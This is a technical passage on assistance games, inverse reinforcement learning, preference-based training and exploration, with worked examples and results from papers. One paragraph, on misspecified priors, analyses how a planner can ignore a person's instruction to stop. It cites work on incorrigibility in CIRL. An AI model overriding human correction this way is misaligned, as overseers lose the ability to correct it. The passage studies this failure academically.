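All these problems were small. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied assistance games to a version of the building game Minecraft, in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 positions and ten block types. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and each player has over 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment. No method could list that many goals or store a vector with an entry for each.

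Laidlaw and colleagues first fix a model of the person, which leaves an ordinary POMDP for the assistant. In place of sweeps over beliefs, their algorithm searches a tree of possible continuations from the current history, as DeepMind's AlphaZero does for chess and Go. AlphaZero knows the rules and the score. The assistant knows neither the goal nor the person's next move, so a neural network reads the history and predicts both. It also suggests promising actions and estimates the value of the positions where the search stops. The search repeats these steps:

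1. Choose an action of the assistant that has done well so far or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw the person's action from the network's prediction.
3. Average the reward of the two actions over the predicted goals.
4. On reaching a new position, let the network estimate its value, and use that to update the estimates along the path.

After each round of play, the network learns from the search results, the person's actual moves and the true goals, which are available during training. The predicted goals replace the belief, but the network learns to make them from examples instead of applying Bayes' rule. It predicts the block at each position separately. These predictions are enough to compute the expected reward of placing a single block, but they can't represent that a house is either all wood or all stone.

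In the first test, a simulated person trained on human play built 1,000 houses that had not appeared in training. The comparison was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns from rewards without searching or predicting the goal.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
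| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The network did just as well without the search after training, so the advantage comes from what it learned, not from extra computation during play. With a more realistic simulated person, the assistant cut the building actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant that imitated a human expert cut them only to 241.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Participants especially liked that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed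 others like them.

The results are good evidence that the approach can help people in this game, but the guarantees of value iteration do not apply. The network's error is not bounded at every history, so the contraction argument cannot be used to bound the error in the computed values. Searching longer would at best solve the problem as the network predicts it, and those predictions may be wrong. The assistant also learns the best response to one fixed model of the person, whereas CIRL optimises both policies together.

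### Exact and provable results from 2026

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games that need no search through beliefs. They start from an old shortcut called QMDP, which plans as if all doubt disappeared after the current step. In general this is too optimistic. In the running example, again with p = 0.7 but now with a tutor who never comments, QMDP values staying at 9.43 and going at 9, so it stays, because its calculation treats w as known from the next step on. It makes the same choice at every step and earns 7 on average.

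The shortcut is exact if the person's first action really does settle the matter. In the example of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one more each. The goal is either two blocks at the side or one at the side and one on top. A literal robot assumes that the person builds as if she were alone. Under the first goal she would have to place her block at the side. Under the second, either position would do, so she would choose the side half the time. If the robot's prior for the first goal is b, a block at the side raises this to at most

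2b/(1+b),

however rational the robot takes her to be. For b below 1/3 the result is below 1/2, so the robot puts its own block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot infers the second goal. Either way it completes the second structure, and a person who wants the first one can't get it.

A pragmatic robot instead expects the person to choose her action by considering how a slightly erratic literal robot would respond. If she had the second goal, she would put her block on top, because that removes all doubt. The pragmatic robot can therefore infer the first goal from a block at the side, whatever the prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal solution of the whole game if every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward. It takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal. The office-supplies game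 meets neither condition, because three actions can't distinguish infinitely many values of θ and the useful signal reduces the reward.

When the two players meet many times, they can learn to cooperate without computing a solution first. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study T rounds in which the person sees a state hidden from the assistant, and the assistant sees only her actions. Their algorithms run in polynomial time and achieve at least a fraction 1−1/e, about 63%, of the best joint policy's total reward, minus a shortfall of order T^(3/4) up to logarithmic factors. The shortfall per round shrinks like T^(−1/4), so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that guaranteeing any larger fraction is computationally intractable.

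### When the prior or the model of the person is wrong

Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. Suppose the planner believes that w is uniform on 0 to 0.8, but the true value is 0.95. Going is best for every w the planner considers possible, so information has no value and it goes without asking, which loses 0.5. If the person tells it to stay, the instruction can at most move the belief towards 0.8, where staying is still worth only 8, so the planner goes anyway.

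This is a serious problem for the claim that uncertainty about the reward makes a machine accept correction. The standard model assumes that the machine has the right form of the reward function and lacks only the parameter. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) drops this assumption and re-examines the claim for a machine whose reward function may be wrong. A prior that excludes nothing is a limited remedy. If the planner spreads a total probability of 1% evenly over values of w between 0.9 and 1, it expects to gain only 0.005 in reward from learning whether w exceeds 0.9, and it won't ask if asking would reduce the reward by more than that.

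A prior that is only slightly wrong does limited damage on average. Let b be the true distribution of rewards among users and b̂ the planner's prior. The step that bounded the error of a point-based backup also shows that planning with b̂ loses at most

‖b − b̂‖ (r_max − r_min)/(1−γ),

where ‖b − b̂‖ adds up the differences in probability. But this is an average over users. Someone with a rare reward that the prior left out can lose far more than the average.

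The model of the person can be wrong too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the standard models of behaviour are well known to be wrong in most applications. It cites experiments in which this caused large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the models improved. In a navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot expected its teacher to be. The robot did best when it expected some mistakes. It learned nothing when it expected random behaviour, and when it expected perfection it could not tell apart the many rewards with the same best route.

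The results with AssistanceZero are consistent with this. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different models of the person. The two models that chose actions only to maximise reward predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of recorded play. Eighteen recorded sessions by five people provided enough data for these models.

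Critics have argued that pragmatic robots are especially fragile because they depend on a person who really is trying to teach. The block game shows how much this can matter. Suppose the prior for the first goal is 0.2 and accurate.

| Robot | Person builds as if alone | Person signals her goal |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80% correct | 80% correct |
| Pragmatic | 60% correct | 100% correct |

The pragmatic robot does worse with a person who doesn't signal, because it interprets every block at the side as a request for the first goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control because it responds more strongly to what she does, even if its model of her is inaccurate. The table is consistent with both positions. The literal robot's 80% includes nobody who wants the first structure, and those people can do nothing to get it. With the pragmatic robot,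 anyone who learns the convention can get either structure.

A pilot study by Malik and colleagues suggested that people do teach robots by signaling in this way, but the researchers call it very preliminary. In their simulations, a person who signaled got the right recipe more than 90% of the time, averaged over the different models of her used to train the robot. This held even when she made mistakes. A person who cooked as if alone succeeded about 70% of the time, or 40% if she also made mistakes. An optimal pair of policies also requires both players to follow the same convention, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program the person to do so.

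Sensor errors raise a different problem when they distort the evidence about rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a learner can still learn the true reward in most realistic cases if it can check one source against another, such as stories about how people behave. CIRL is a borderline case for such checks, and the paper concludes that the learner usually can't learn the true reward there.

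*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that some human values may have no common measure, in which case there is no true utility function for the hidden parameter to represent. It grants that assistance games handle uncertainty better than other approaches, but the uncertainty is only about which utility function the person has, and the games assume that she has one. Adding more candidates to the prior does not help, because every candidate is a reward function. Interactive value iteration also assumes that a true reward function exists.

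## Inferring the reward from behaviour during value iteration

A planner can also learn the reward from a record of what someone did. Suppose a dispatcher has steered the delivery robot by hand for a year, and we have a log of every state and choice. Unlike the person in an assistance game, she was doing her job and not trying to inform anyone. Economists call inferring her reward from this log "structural estimation", and computer scientists call it "inverse reinforcement learning".

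If she always took the best action, we could learn little about the reward from the log. In the running example, if someone always goes, we can infer only that w is at most 0.9. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such a policy shows which action is best but not by how much. Most methods therefore assume that people sometimes take worse actions, but less often when those actions lose more reward.

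### The softmax model and its likelihood

Let r_θ be the reward with parameter θ. The softmax model assumes that a person in state s takes action a with probability

π_θ(a|s) = exp(Q_θ(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q_θ(s,b)/λ),

where the sum runs over all actions b and Q_θ(s,a) = r_θ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V_θ(s′). The number λ measures how noisy the choices are. The values satisfy a "soft" Bellman equation with a smooth function in place of the maximum:

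V_θ(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q_θ(s,a)/λ).

One justification for the softmax formula is that each action comes with a random extra payoff that the person sees and we don't. The formula is exact if these payoffs are independent and follow a suitably scaled extreme-value distribution. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) derives the same formulas for a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, equal to λ times the entropy of her choices. Either way, the soft Bellman operator is still a γ-contraction, because no V_θ(s) can change by more than the largest change in any Q_θ(s,a). Sweeps therefore converge at the usual rate.

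The best-fitting θ maximises the likelihood of the log, which is the product of π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) over all recorded choices. The transition probabilities are known here, so their factors don't depend on θ and can be left out. Each π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) contains V_θ, so every new θ requires solving the MDP again.

Suppose that λ = 0.1 in the running example, and that someone started in s0 80 times and chose "stay" 20 times in total before going. That makes 100 choices.

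| w | Probability of "stay" | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.0% | −64.2 |
| 0.7 | 13.3% | −51.7 |
| 0.741 | 20.0% | −50.0 |
| 0.8 | 35.2% | −55.6 |
| 0.9 | 83.5% | −147.8 |

The best fit is w = 0.741, with a standard error of about 0.02. At w = 0.9, the two actions would be equally good for a perfect planner, but this person mostly stays, because staying keeps the choice open and "go" may come with a better extra payoff next time.

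If we ignored the future and compared only the immediate rewards w and 0, the same data would give w = −0.14. We therefore need correct values before we can use the likelihood to infer w.

### Solving the MDP for every parameter

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, estimated the costs that Harold Zurcher, head of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, seemed to have in mind when he decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine. Rust inferred these costs from ten years of monthly data on 104 buses. The state was the mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. Operating costs depended on mileage and included the goodwill the company lost when a bus broke down, for which Rust had no records.

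His nested fixed point algorithm has two loops:

1. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for the current θ.
2. The outer loop computes the likelihood and its derivatives, moves θ uphill, and returns to the inner loop.

Sweeps alone are too slow for the inner loop. At Rust's monthly discount factor of 0.9999, cutting the error a thousandfold takes about 69,000 sweeps. Rust's software therefore combines sweeps with Newton-Kantorovich steps, each of which solves a system of linear equations. Two such steps found the 90 values almost to machine precision and supplied the derivatives for the outer loop as a by-product.

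On an IBM PC, with about 16,000 monthly observations, the inner loop took 60 seconds and the rest of the evaluation took 180 seconds. Interleaving could therefore have saved at most a quarter of the time. The inner loop takes a larger share when each decision-maker in the data has a different reward. With 100 firms and 100 trial values of each firm's own parameter, a single evaluation of the likelihood requires 10,000 solutions.

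### One backup per parameter draw

Imai, Jain and Ching (2009), in *Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, removed the inner loop. They use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm to estimate a probability distribution over θ rather than a single best value. The algorithm moves through the possible parameters, visiting each region in proportion to its probability given the data. It normally needs thousands of draws and a solved MDP for each one.

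Their version stores the value table from every draw and uses it again for similar parameters. One round has four steps:

1. Draw a candidate θ* at random, near the current θ.
2. Estimate the future values for both parameters by averaging stored tables, with more weight on tables from nearby parameters.
3. Use these values to compute the two likelihoods. Accept θ* with a probability that depends on how well it explains the data compared with θ, taking account of the prior.
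4. Run one backup in every state with the reward for θ*, and store the new table whether or not θ* was accepted.

If Vₙ is the table that was stored for θₙ, the average in the second step is

V̂(s,θ) = Σ K((θ − θₙ)/h) Vₙ(s) / Σ K((θ − θₙ)/h),

where the sums run over the N most recent tables. The kernel K is a bell-shaped function, and the bandwidth h sets its width. With a Gaussian kernel and h = 0.05, a table from a w that is 0.05 away has 61% of the weight of a table from the same w, and one that is 0.15 away has about 1%.

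Imai and colleagues prove that the averaged values converge in probability to the true ones, uniformly over all states and parameters. The draws then behave more and more like those of the ordinary algorithm with exact solutions, whose distribution converges to the correct belief from any starting point. The main conditions are:

- The possible parameters form a closed and bounded set, and the candidates can land anywhere in it, so every neighbourhood is visited again and again.
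- Rewards are bounded, and rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with θ.
- The discount factor is known and below 1.
- The number N of averaged tables grows without limit, but the oldest tables drop out.
- The bandwidth h shrinks to zero so slowly that N·h^(9J) still tends to infinity, where J is the number of parameters.

The last condition is very demanding. To halve h while keeping N·h^(9J) constant, N must grow 512-fold with one parameter and about 10²⁴-fold with nine. The theorem therefore guarantees the right answer in the limit but provides little information about a run of realistic length.

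The evidence for realistic runs comes from simulations. Imai and colleagues generated data for 100 firms that decide in each of 100 periods whether to be in a market. The model had nine unknown parameters, and each firm had its own profit coefficient. They made 10,000 draws, discarded the first half, and averaged at most 1,000 tables.

| Method | Computing time | Mean profit coefficient (true value 0.2) |
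|---|---|---|
| One backup per draw | 4 hours | 0.201 |
| Maximum likelihood, 100 trial values per firm | 21 hours | 0.170 |
| Maximum likelihood, 20 trial values per firm | 8 hours 43 minutes | 0.145 |

The Bayesian algorithm with full solutions took 31 hours. The estimates of the other parameters were also close to their true values, even when the search started at half those values. But the data came from the same model that the algorithm fitted, so the test checks the computation but not the softmax assumption.

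According to Imai and colleagues, raising the discount factor γ from 0.6 to 0.98 makes the full-solution methods 20 times slower but doesn't slow their own method, because it runs one backup per draw whatever the value of γ. But errors in the stored tables fade more slowly when γ is close to 1, so more of the early draws may be unreliable. Averaging thousands of tables can also eventually take more computation than solving the MDP.

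All of these models require the extra payoffs to be independent over time, given the observed state. A hidden engine fault that lasts for months would violate this requirement. *Inference in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Serially Correlated Unobserved State Variables* (Norets, 2009) developed a related Bayesian method for such lasting influences.

### One policy improvement per gradient step

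Most computer scientists want a single estimate and have rewards with many parameters, often the weights of a neural network. Averaging over nearby parameters is impractical for such rewards. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) instead keeps one policy and improves it once for each change of the reward.

Their likelihood discounts the logarithm of each choice's probability by γᵗ. Since log π_θ(a|s) = (Q_θ(s,a) − V_θ(s))/λ, almost all the values cancel in the sum, and the expected log-likelihood is

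L(θ) = (1/λ) { E[Σ γᵗ r_θ(sₜ,aₜ)] − E[V_θ(s₀)] },

with the first expectation over the observed person's behaviour. Its gradient is

∇L(θ) = (1/λ) { E_person[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ)] − E_model[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ)] }.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇r_θ is the feature vector, and the gradient depends on the difference between the observed and predicted feature counts. In the running example, only the number of stays matters. The observed person's expected discounted number of stays is 0.244, while the model with w = 0.5 predicts 0.019, so the gradient is positive and w increases.

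Each iteration of the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the soft Q-values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Replace the policy with the softmax of these values.
3. Draw one recorded trajectory of the person and simulate one trajectory of the new policy.
4. Add up the discounted reward gradients along both trajectories, and move θ by α times the difference.

The first two steps make up one round of soft policy iteration. The theory assumes that the Q-values are exact, while the experiments approximate them with a few updates of a neural network.

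Zeng and colleagues prove that, over a run of K iterations with step size α proportional to 1/√K, two averages shrink like 1/√K: the gap between the logarithms of the current policy and of the optimal policy for the current reward, and the squared gradient of L. Reducing the typical size of the gradient itself by a factor of ten may therefore take 10,000 times as many iterations. Because these bounds apply to averages over the run, they don't guarantee that the last iterate is a good one.

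The proof requires the reward to change smoothly with θ. It also requires that every policy can lead from any state to any other without falling into a fixed cycle. The running example violates this second condition because no policy leads back from s1.

A small gradient means that θ is near a stationary point, which may be only a local optimum. If the reward is linear in θ, however, every stationary point is a global maximum because L(θ) is concave. Its first term is then linear, and V_θ(s₀) is convex like the ordinary optimal value, since a policy's entropy doesn't depend on θ. For neural networks, *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) analyses a single-loop algorithm that can reach the global optimum, but the proof requires very wide networks.

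Zeng and colleagues tested the method on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with a single recorded trajectory to learn from. The table shows average scores under the true reward. One version of the method learns a reward for states only, and the other for states and actions. The strongest competitor, f-IRL, is designed to match how often the expert visits each state.

| Task | Copying the actions | f-IRL | States only | States and actions | Expert |
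|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

The better of the two versions beats f-IRL on every task, but by less than 3% on all except Ant. Neither version wins on every task, and someone who doesn't know the true reward can't pick the better one afterwards. The results support the claim that a single loop doesn't reduce quality more strongly than the claim that it improves performance.

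### When the reward moves too fast

Dropping the inner loop means that the policy always lags behind the reward. Let gₖ be the largest error in the soft Q-values at iteration k. Zeng and colleagues show that

gₖ ≤ γgₖ₋₁ + 2L‖θₖ − θₖ₋₁‖,

where L here is a constant that limits how fast the optimal Q-values change with θ. This is the error recursion of nonstationary value iteration, with the movement of the parameter as the new error. If every step has length d, the gap settles at or below 2Ld/(1−γ). The step size must therefore go to zero for the gap to vanish, but not so fast that θ stops before it reaches a good fit. Choosing α proportional to 1/√K balances the two.

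Imai and colleagues' parameter draws never slow down, and their proof uses the bandwidth h in place of the step size. Reusing a table computed for one parameter at another about h away adds an error proportional to h, and each backup shrinks older errors by a factor of γ.

To see what can go wrong, suppose someone may take a job that pays θ in every period forever, or 10 at once. She takes the job half the time, so it must be worth 10 to her. With γ = 0.9 this gives θ = 1. (Her choice is made once, so entropy plays no further role.) An algorithm that doesn't know this keeps an estimate v of the job's value. In each round it runs one sweep and adjusts θ in proportion to the shortfall:

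vₖ₊₁ = θₖ + 0.9vₖ,
θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α(10 − vₖ).

A nested method would use the exact value 10θₖ instead of vₖ. The table shows the long-run factor by which the size of the error changes each round.

| α | Exact value in each round | One sweep per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.975 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 1.025 |

With α = 0.15 and both estimates starting at zero, θ goes to 1.5, 0.75 and 1.125 under the nested method and soon settles at 1. With one sweep per round, θ climbs to 5.39 by the fifth round, because v stays below 10 until then. The value v then overshoots 10, θ falls too far, and the swings keep growing. With α = 0.1, the swings stay the same size.

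In this example, single sweeps converge when α is below 1−γ, and exact values converge when α is below 2(1−γ). The best factor single sweeps can reach is 0.95, at α = 0.0025. Interleaving therefore needs less computation per round but more rounds, so it saves time only if the savings per round outweigh the extra rounds.

### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

An algorithm can converge perfectly and still return the wrong reward, because several rewards may fit the behaviour equally well. Cao and colleagues describe all of them for the softmax model. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any number v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward makes π the softmax policy and v its value function:

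r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Solving log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ for the reward shows that behaviour does not determine it uniquely. With S states and A actions, there are SA rewards to infer, but the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour provides only S(A−1) independent numbers. This leaves S degrees of freedom in the reward undetermined, even with unlimited data.

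In the running example, the probability of "stay" is the only observation. It was enough to determine w because we had set r1 = 0 and r3 = 1. When the planner only looks for the best policy, this is just a choice of zero point and unit. But λ = 0.1 already fixes the unit here, so r3 = 1 is a real assumption about how much the person likes s1. Without it, choosing v = 0 in both states gives another perfect fit:

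| | r1 ("go") | r2 ("stay") | r3 (in s1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0 | 0.741 | 1 |
| Reward B | −0.022 | −0.161 | 0 |

Reward A describes someone who goes because of what s1 offers, while reward B describes someone who gets nothing from s1 but slightly prefers the act of going. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse methods tacitly assume a short-sighted person like the second.

The noise level λ is uncertain too. If we keep r1 = 0 and r3 = 1, then λ = 0.1 with w = 0.741 fits the data exactly as well as λ = 0.5 with w = 0.106. Rust likewise could not identify the overall level of operating costs or the scale of the unobserved ones, so he fixed both by convention and used the price of a replacement engine, about $8,000, to convert the scale into dollars.

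Behaviour alone does not determine even the discount factor, because the formula gives a suitable reward for every γ, including zero. Rust still concluded that the data "clearly reject" a Zurcher who ignores the future. He could test this only because he had restricted the reward by assuming that operating costs followed a simple curve and that a new engine cost the same at any mileage. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, recoded the model, corrected two types of errors, and found that the p-value rose from 0.053 to 0.078. The evidence still favours a forward-looking Zurcher, but it is too weak to justify Rust's "clearly".

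The convergence theorems still hold with flat directions like these, because a concave likelihood can have a flat top and the algorithm may stop anywhere on it. A single environment identifies the reward only partially, so *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one reward by least squares and proves how accurately it can be recovered from a finite data set.

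### Which differences matter when the environment changes

In the environment where we observed the person, each of these rewards gives the same softmax policy when paired with its own λ, so we can use any of them to imitate her. The choice matters when we plan for a different environment.

Suppose the door to s1 jams and "go" now leads back to s0. Under reward A, always staying is worth 7.41 and always going is worth 0. Under reward B, going is worth −0.022 and staying is worth −0.161, so a planner that learned B would keep trying the door and lose 7.41 if A is the true reward.

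Part of the difference between A and B would be harmless if we stored it separately for each transition. For a fixed λ, two rewards with the same softmax policy always differ by a term u(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) u(s′) for some function u. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adding u(s) − γu(s′) to the reward for each transition, which is called potential-based shaping, never changes the optimal policy, whatever the transition probabilities are. But reward B's table has one number for "go", which includes the value of arriving in s1, so the shaping term stays the same when the destination changes. If the term changed with the destination, it would lower both actions by 0.902, and staying would keep its advantage of 0.741.

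As before, shifting all rewards by a constant is harmless, and so is rescaling them if λ is rescaled too. But an error in λ alone can lead to the wrong plan. If the discount factor drops to 0.5, staying becomes optimal when w exceeds 0.5, so the two fits with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 lead to opposite plans.

More varied observations can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that if λ is known, behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. In the running example, behaviour under γ yields the equation

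γ(r3 − r1) − (r2 − r1) = λ[(1−γ) log(1−p) − log p],

where p is the probability of "stay". The 20% observed at γ = 0.9 make the right-hand side 0.159. If the same person stays 99.2% of the time at γ = 0.5, it is −0.241. Subtracting the two equations gives 0.4(r3 − r1) = 0.4, so r3 − r1 = 1 and r2 − r1 = 0.741. If the discount stands for the chance that the work will end, we could collect such data by watching people on long and short contracts.

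Another way is to restrict the reward, for instance to depend on the state alone. Zeng and colleagues tested this by learning a reward from a simulated four-legged robot and using it to train a disabled version of the robot. The disabled robot scored 188 with the state-only reward, 156 with f-IRL's reward, 130 with the reward from AIRL, an adversarial method, and −1 with IQ-Learn's. It scored 320 with the true reward. IQ-Learn learns Q-values and derives the reward from them, so its reward depends on the old robot's dynamics, much as reward B depends on the old door.

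Restricting the reward helps only if the true reward satisfies the restriction. In the running example, a state-only reward must have r1 = r2, and the 20% rate of staying then implies r3 − r1 = 0.176. This answer is unique, but it is wrong if A is the true reward, and it makes staying and going look equally good when the door is jammed.

### Bilevel methods and language models

Fitting a reward to behaviour is a bilevel optimisation problem. The upper problem is to adjust the reward parameters θ, and the lower problem is to find the best policy for that θ. Recent work applies the same structure to preferences. A person compares two short clips of a robot's behaviour. The upper problem is then to fit the reward to her answers, and the lower problem is to train the robot on that reward, after which its behaviour supplies new clips.

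The clips come from the current policy, so changing θ also changes the data on which the reward is judged. A gradient that includes this effect, as it must here, is called a hypergradient. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) proposes a hypergradient method and tests it on a simulated walker and a simulated running cheetah, with several reward networks of about 130,000 parameters each. The algorithm queries the pairs of clips on which these networks disagree most. According to *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026), most theory in this area assumes that the lower problem has no constraints. That theory would not cover a robot that must keep its expected number of scratched floors below a limit.

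For language models, the lower problem can have an explicit solution. Developers usually train a model on human preferences in two stages, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes. They first fit a reward r(x,y) for answer y to prompt x, using pairs of answers that people have compared. Then they train the model to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model π_ref. If we treat the whole answer as one action, no later states follow, and a single soft backup solves the problem:

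π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) by adding up all possible answers, so the second stage normally relies on approximate reinforcement learning.

Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x,y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x). The last term is the one free number per state in Cao and colleagues' formula, with prompts as states. The Bradley-Terry model of the comparisons uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so this term cancels. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that the reduction from two levels to one is also exact when people rank several answers generated by the current model.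 The gradient then has an extra term because the model being trained also produces the data.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a version that collects data as it learns. In each round the current model writes two answers to a new prompt, a person picks the better one, and a single update replaces the separate reward and policy steps. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from the best policy grows only like √T, up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero.

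The shortcut works because the answer is a single action. If a model acts in several steps with chance events in between, the values of the states it reaches no longer cancel and have to be computed or estimated. The comparisons must also fit a single numerical reward. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent preferences that run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Such circles can arise when the comparisons come from many people who disagree.

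## Learning the reward by acting: exploration and regret bounds

A delivery robot can also learn its rewards by acting, if it can measure the reward from each action. Its current plan then determines which rewards it learns about, and what it learns affects its next plan.

Suppose the running example has no discounting and restarts in s0 after every episode of ten steps, so the agent can make repeated attempts. Always staying earns 10w per episode and going immediately earns 9, the same values as with γ = 0.9.

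### How certainty equivalence gets stuck

Suppose w is 0.6, and the agent starts with correct estimates of r1 and r2 but estimates r3 as 0. Staying appears to be worth 6 and going appears to be worth 0, so the agent stays. It receives 0.6 at every step, which confirms its estimate of r2 but provides no information about r3. Its next plan is the same, and it earns 6 in every episode, although 9 was available. More sweeps don't help, because the value table is already exact for the estimated rewards. Any initial estimate of r3 below 2/3 has the same effect, since 9·r3 is then less than 6.

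In *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) warn that an agent planning with point estimates may never learn the optimal policy. Gullapalli and Barto's convergence theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the agent tries every action infinitely often.

Occasional random actions would free the agent in this example, but they can be far too slow in larger problems. Suppose a reward lies 20 steps away, and in each state one of two actions leads forward and the other leads back to the start. An agent that acts at random reaches the reward in about one of every million 20-step episodes.

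Overestimates are less dangerous. If the agent wrongly believes that r2 is 1, it stays, observes 0.6 and corrects the estimate. An agent that overestimates rewards therefore tends to visit the places where its estimates are wrong.

### A bonus for rarely tried actions

Optimistic value iteration is designed to overestimate rewards. It adds a bonus to each estimated reward and plans with the sum. The bonus is large enough that the sum is almost certainly at least the true reward.

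The size of the bonus follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average of n independent readings is off by b or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nb²). The estimates should be accurate for all SA state-action pairs and after any number of visits up to the total number of steps T, with overall probability at least 1 − δ. It is enough to allow each of these SAT cases a failure probability of δ/(SAT). Solving 2exp(−2nb²) = δ/(SAT) for b gives

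b(n) = √( ln(2SAT/δ) / (2n) ).

To halve the bonus, the agent needs four times as many visits.

Let r⁺ = r̂ + b. If r⁺ is at least the true reward everywhere, the agent's value table behaves like the upper table in nonstationary value iteration, because raising rewards or values never lowers the result of a backup. In the discounted problem, a table that starts at 1/(1−γ) therefore stays at or above V after every backup, even if the agent runs only one sweep between observations. In an episodic problem, the same argument applies backwards from the last step, after which all values are zero.

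In the running example, suppose the agent knows the transitions and plans for 1,000 episodes, so T is 10,000. With three state-action pairs and δ = 0.05, the bonus is about 2.65/√n. The agent caps r⁺ at 1, the highest possible reward. For simplicity, suppose also that all readings are exact and that the agent initially breaks ties in favour of staying.

At first all three rewards have the optimistic value 1, so the agent stays. After five episodes it has taken "stay" 50 times, and r⁺ for staying has fallen to 0.974. Staying is then worth at most 9.74, while going could be worth 10, so the agent goes and discovers the reward of s1. As the bonus on r1 shrinks, the agent returns to staying for one more episode after 13, 41 and 267 episodes of going. After that, staying can be worth at most 8.96, and the agent never chooses it again. It loses 3 in each of its eight episodes of staying, or 24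 in total, compared with 3,000 for the agent that got stuck.

### Cumulative regret

The standard measure for such agents is cumulative regret, the total shortfall from the optimal policy over K episodes:

Regret(K) = Σ [ V(s₀) − V^πₖ(s₀) ],

where s₀ is the starting state and πₖ is the policy in episode k. Minimax regret, by contrast, limited the worst possible loss of a single plan before anyone knew the reward.

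With known transitions, optimism gives a short proof of a regret bound. Let V⁺ be the value the agent computes for its policy π. Since V ≤ V⁺, the loss in an episode is at most V⁺ − V^π. Both are values of π, so they differ only by the expected sum of r⁺ − r along its path, and each term is at most 2b(n). The agent can therefore lose much only while it takes actions it has rarely tried.

Now add up the bonuses. Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N, a pair with N visits contributes at most √(8LN), where L = ln(2SAT/δ). The visits to all pairs add up to T, so the sum of their square roots is at most √(SAT), and the regret is at most about

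√(8L·SAT).

The bound has a smaller extra term because the agent updates its bonuses only between episodes. In the example, the main term is about 1,830. The bound is loose, but it grows like √T, while the stuck agent's regret grows like T.

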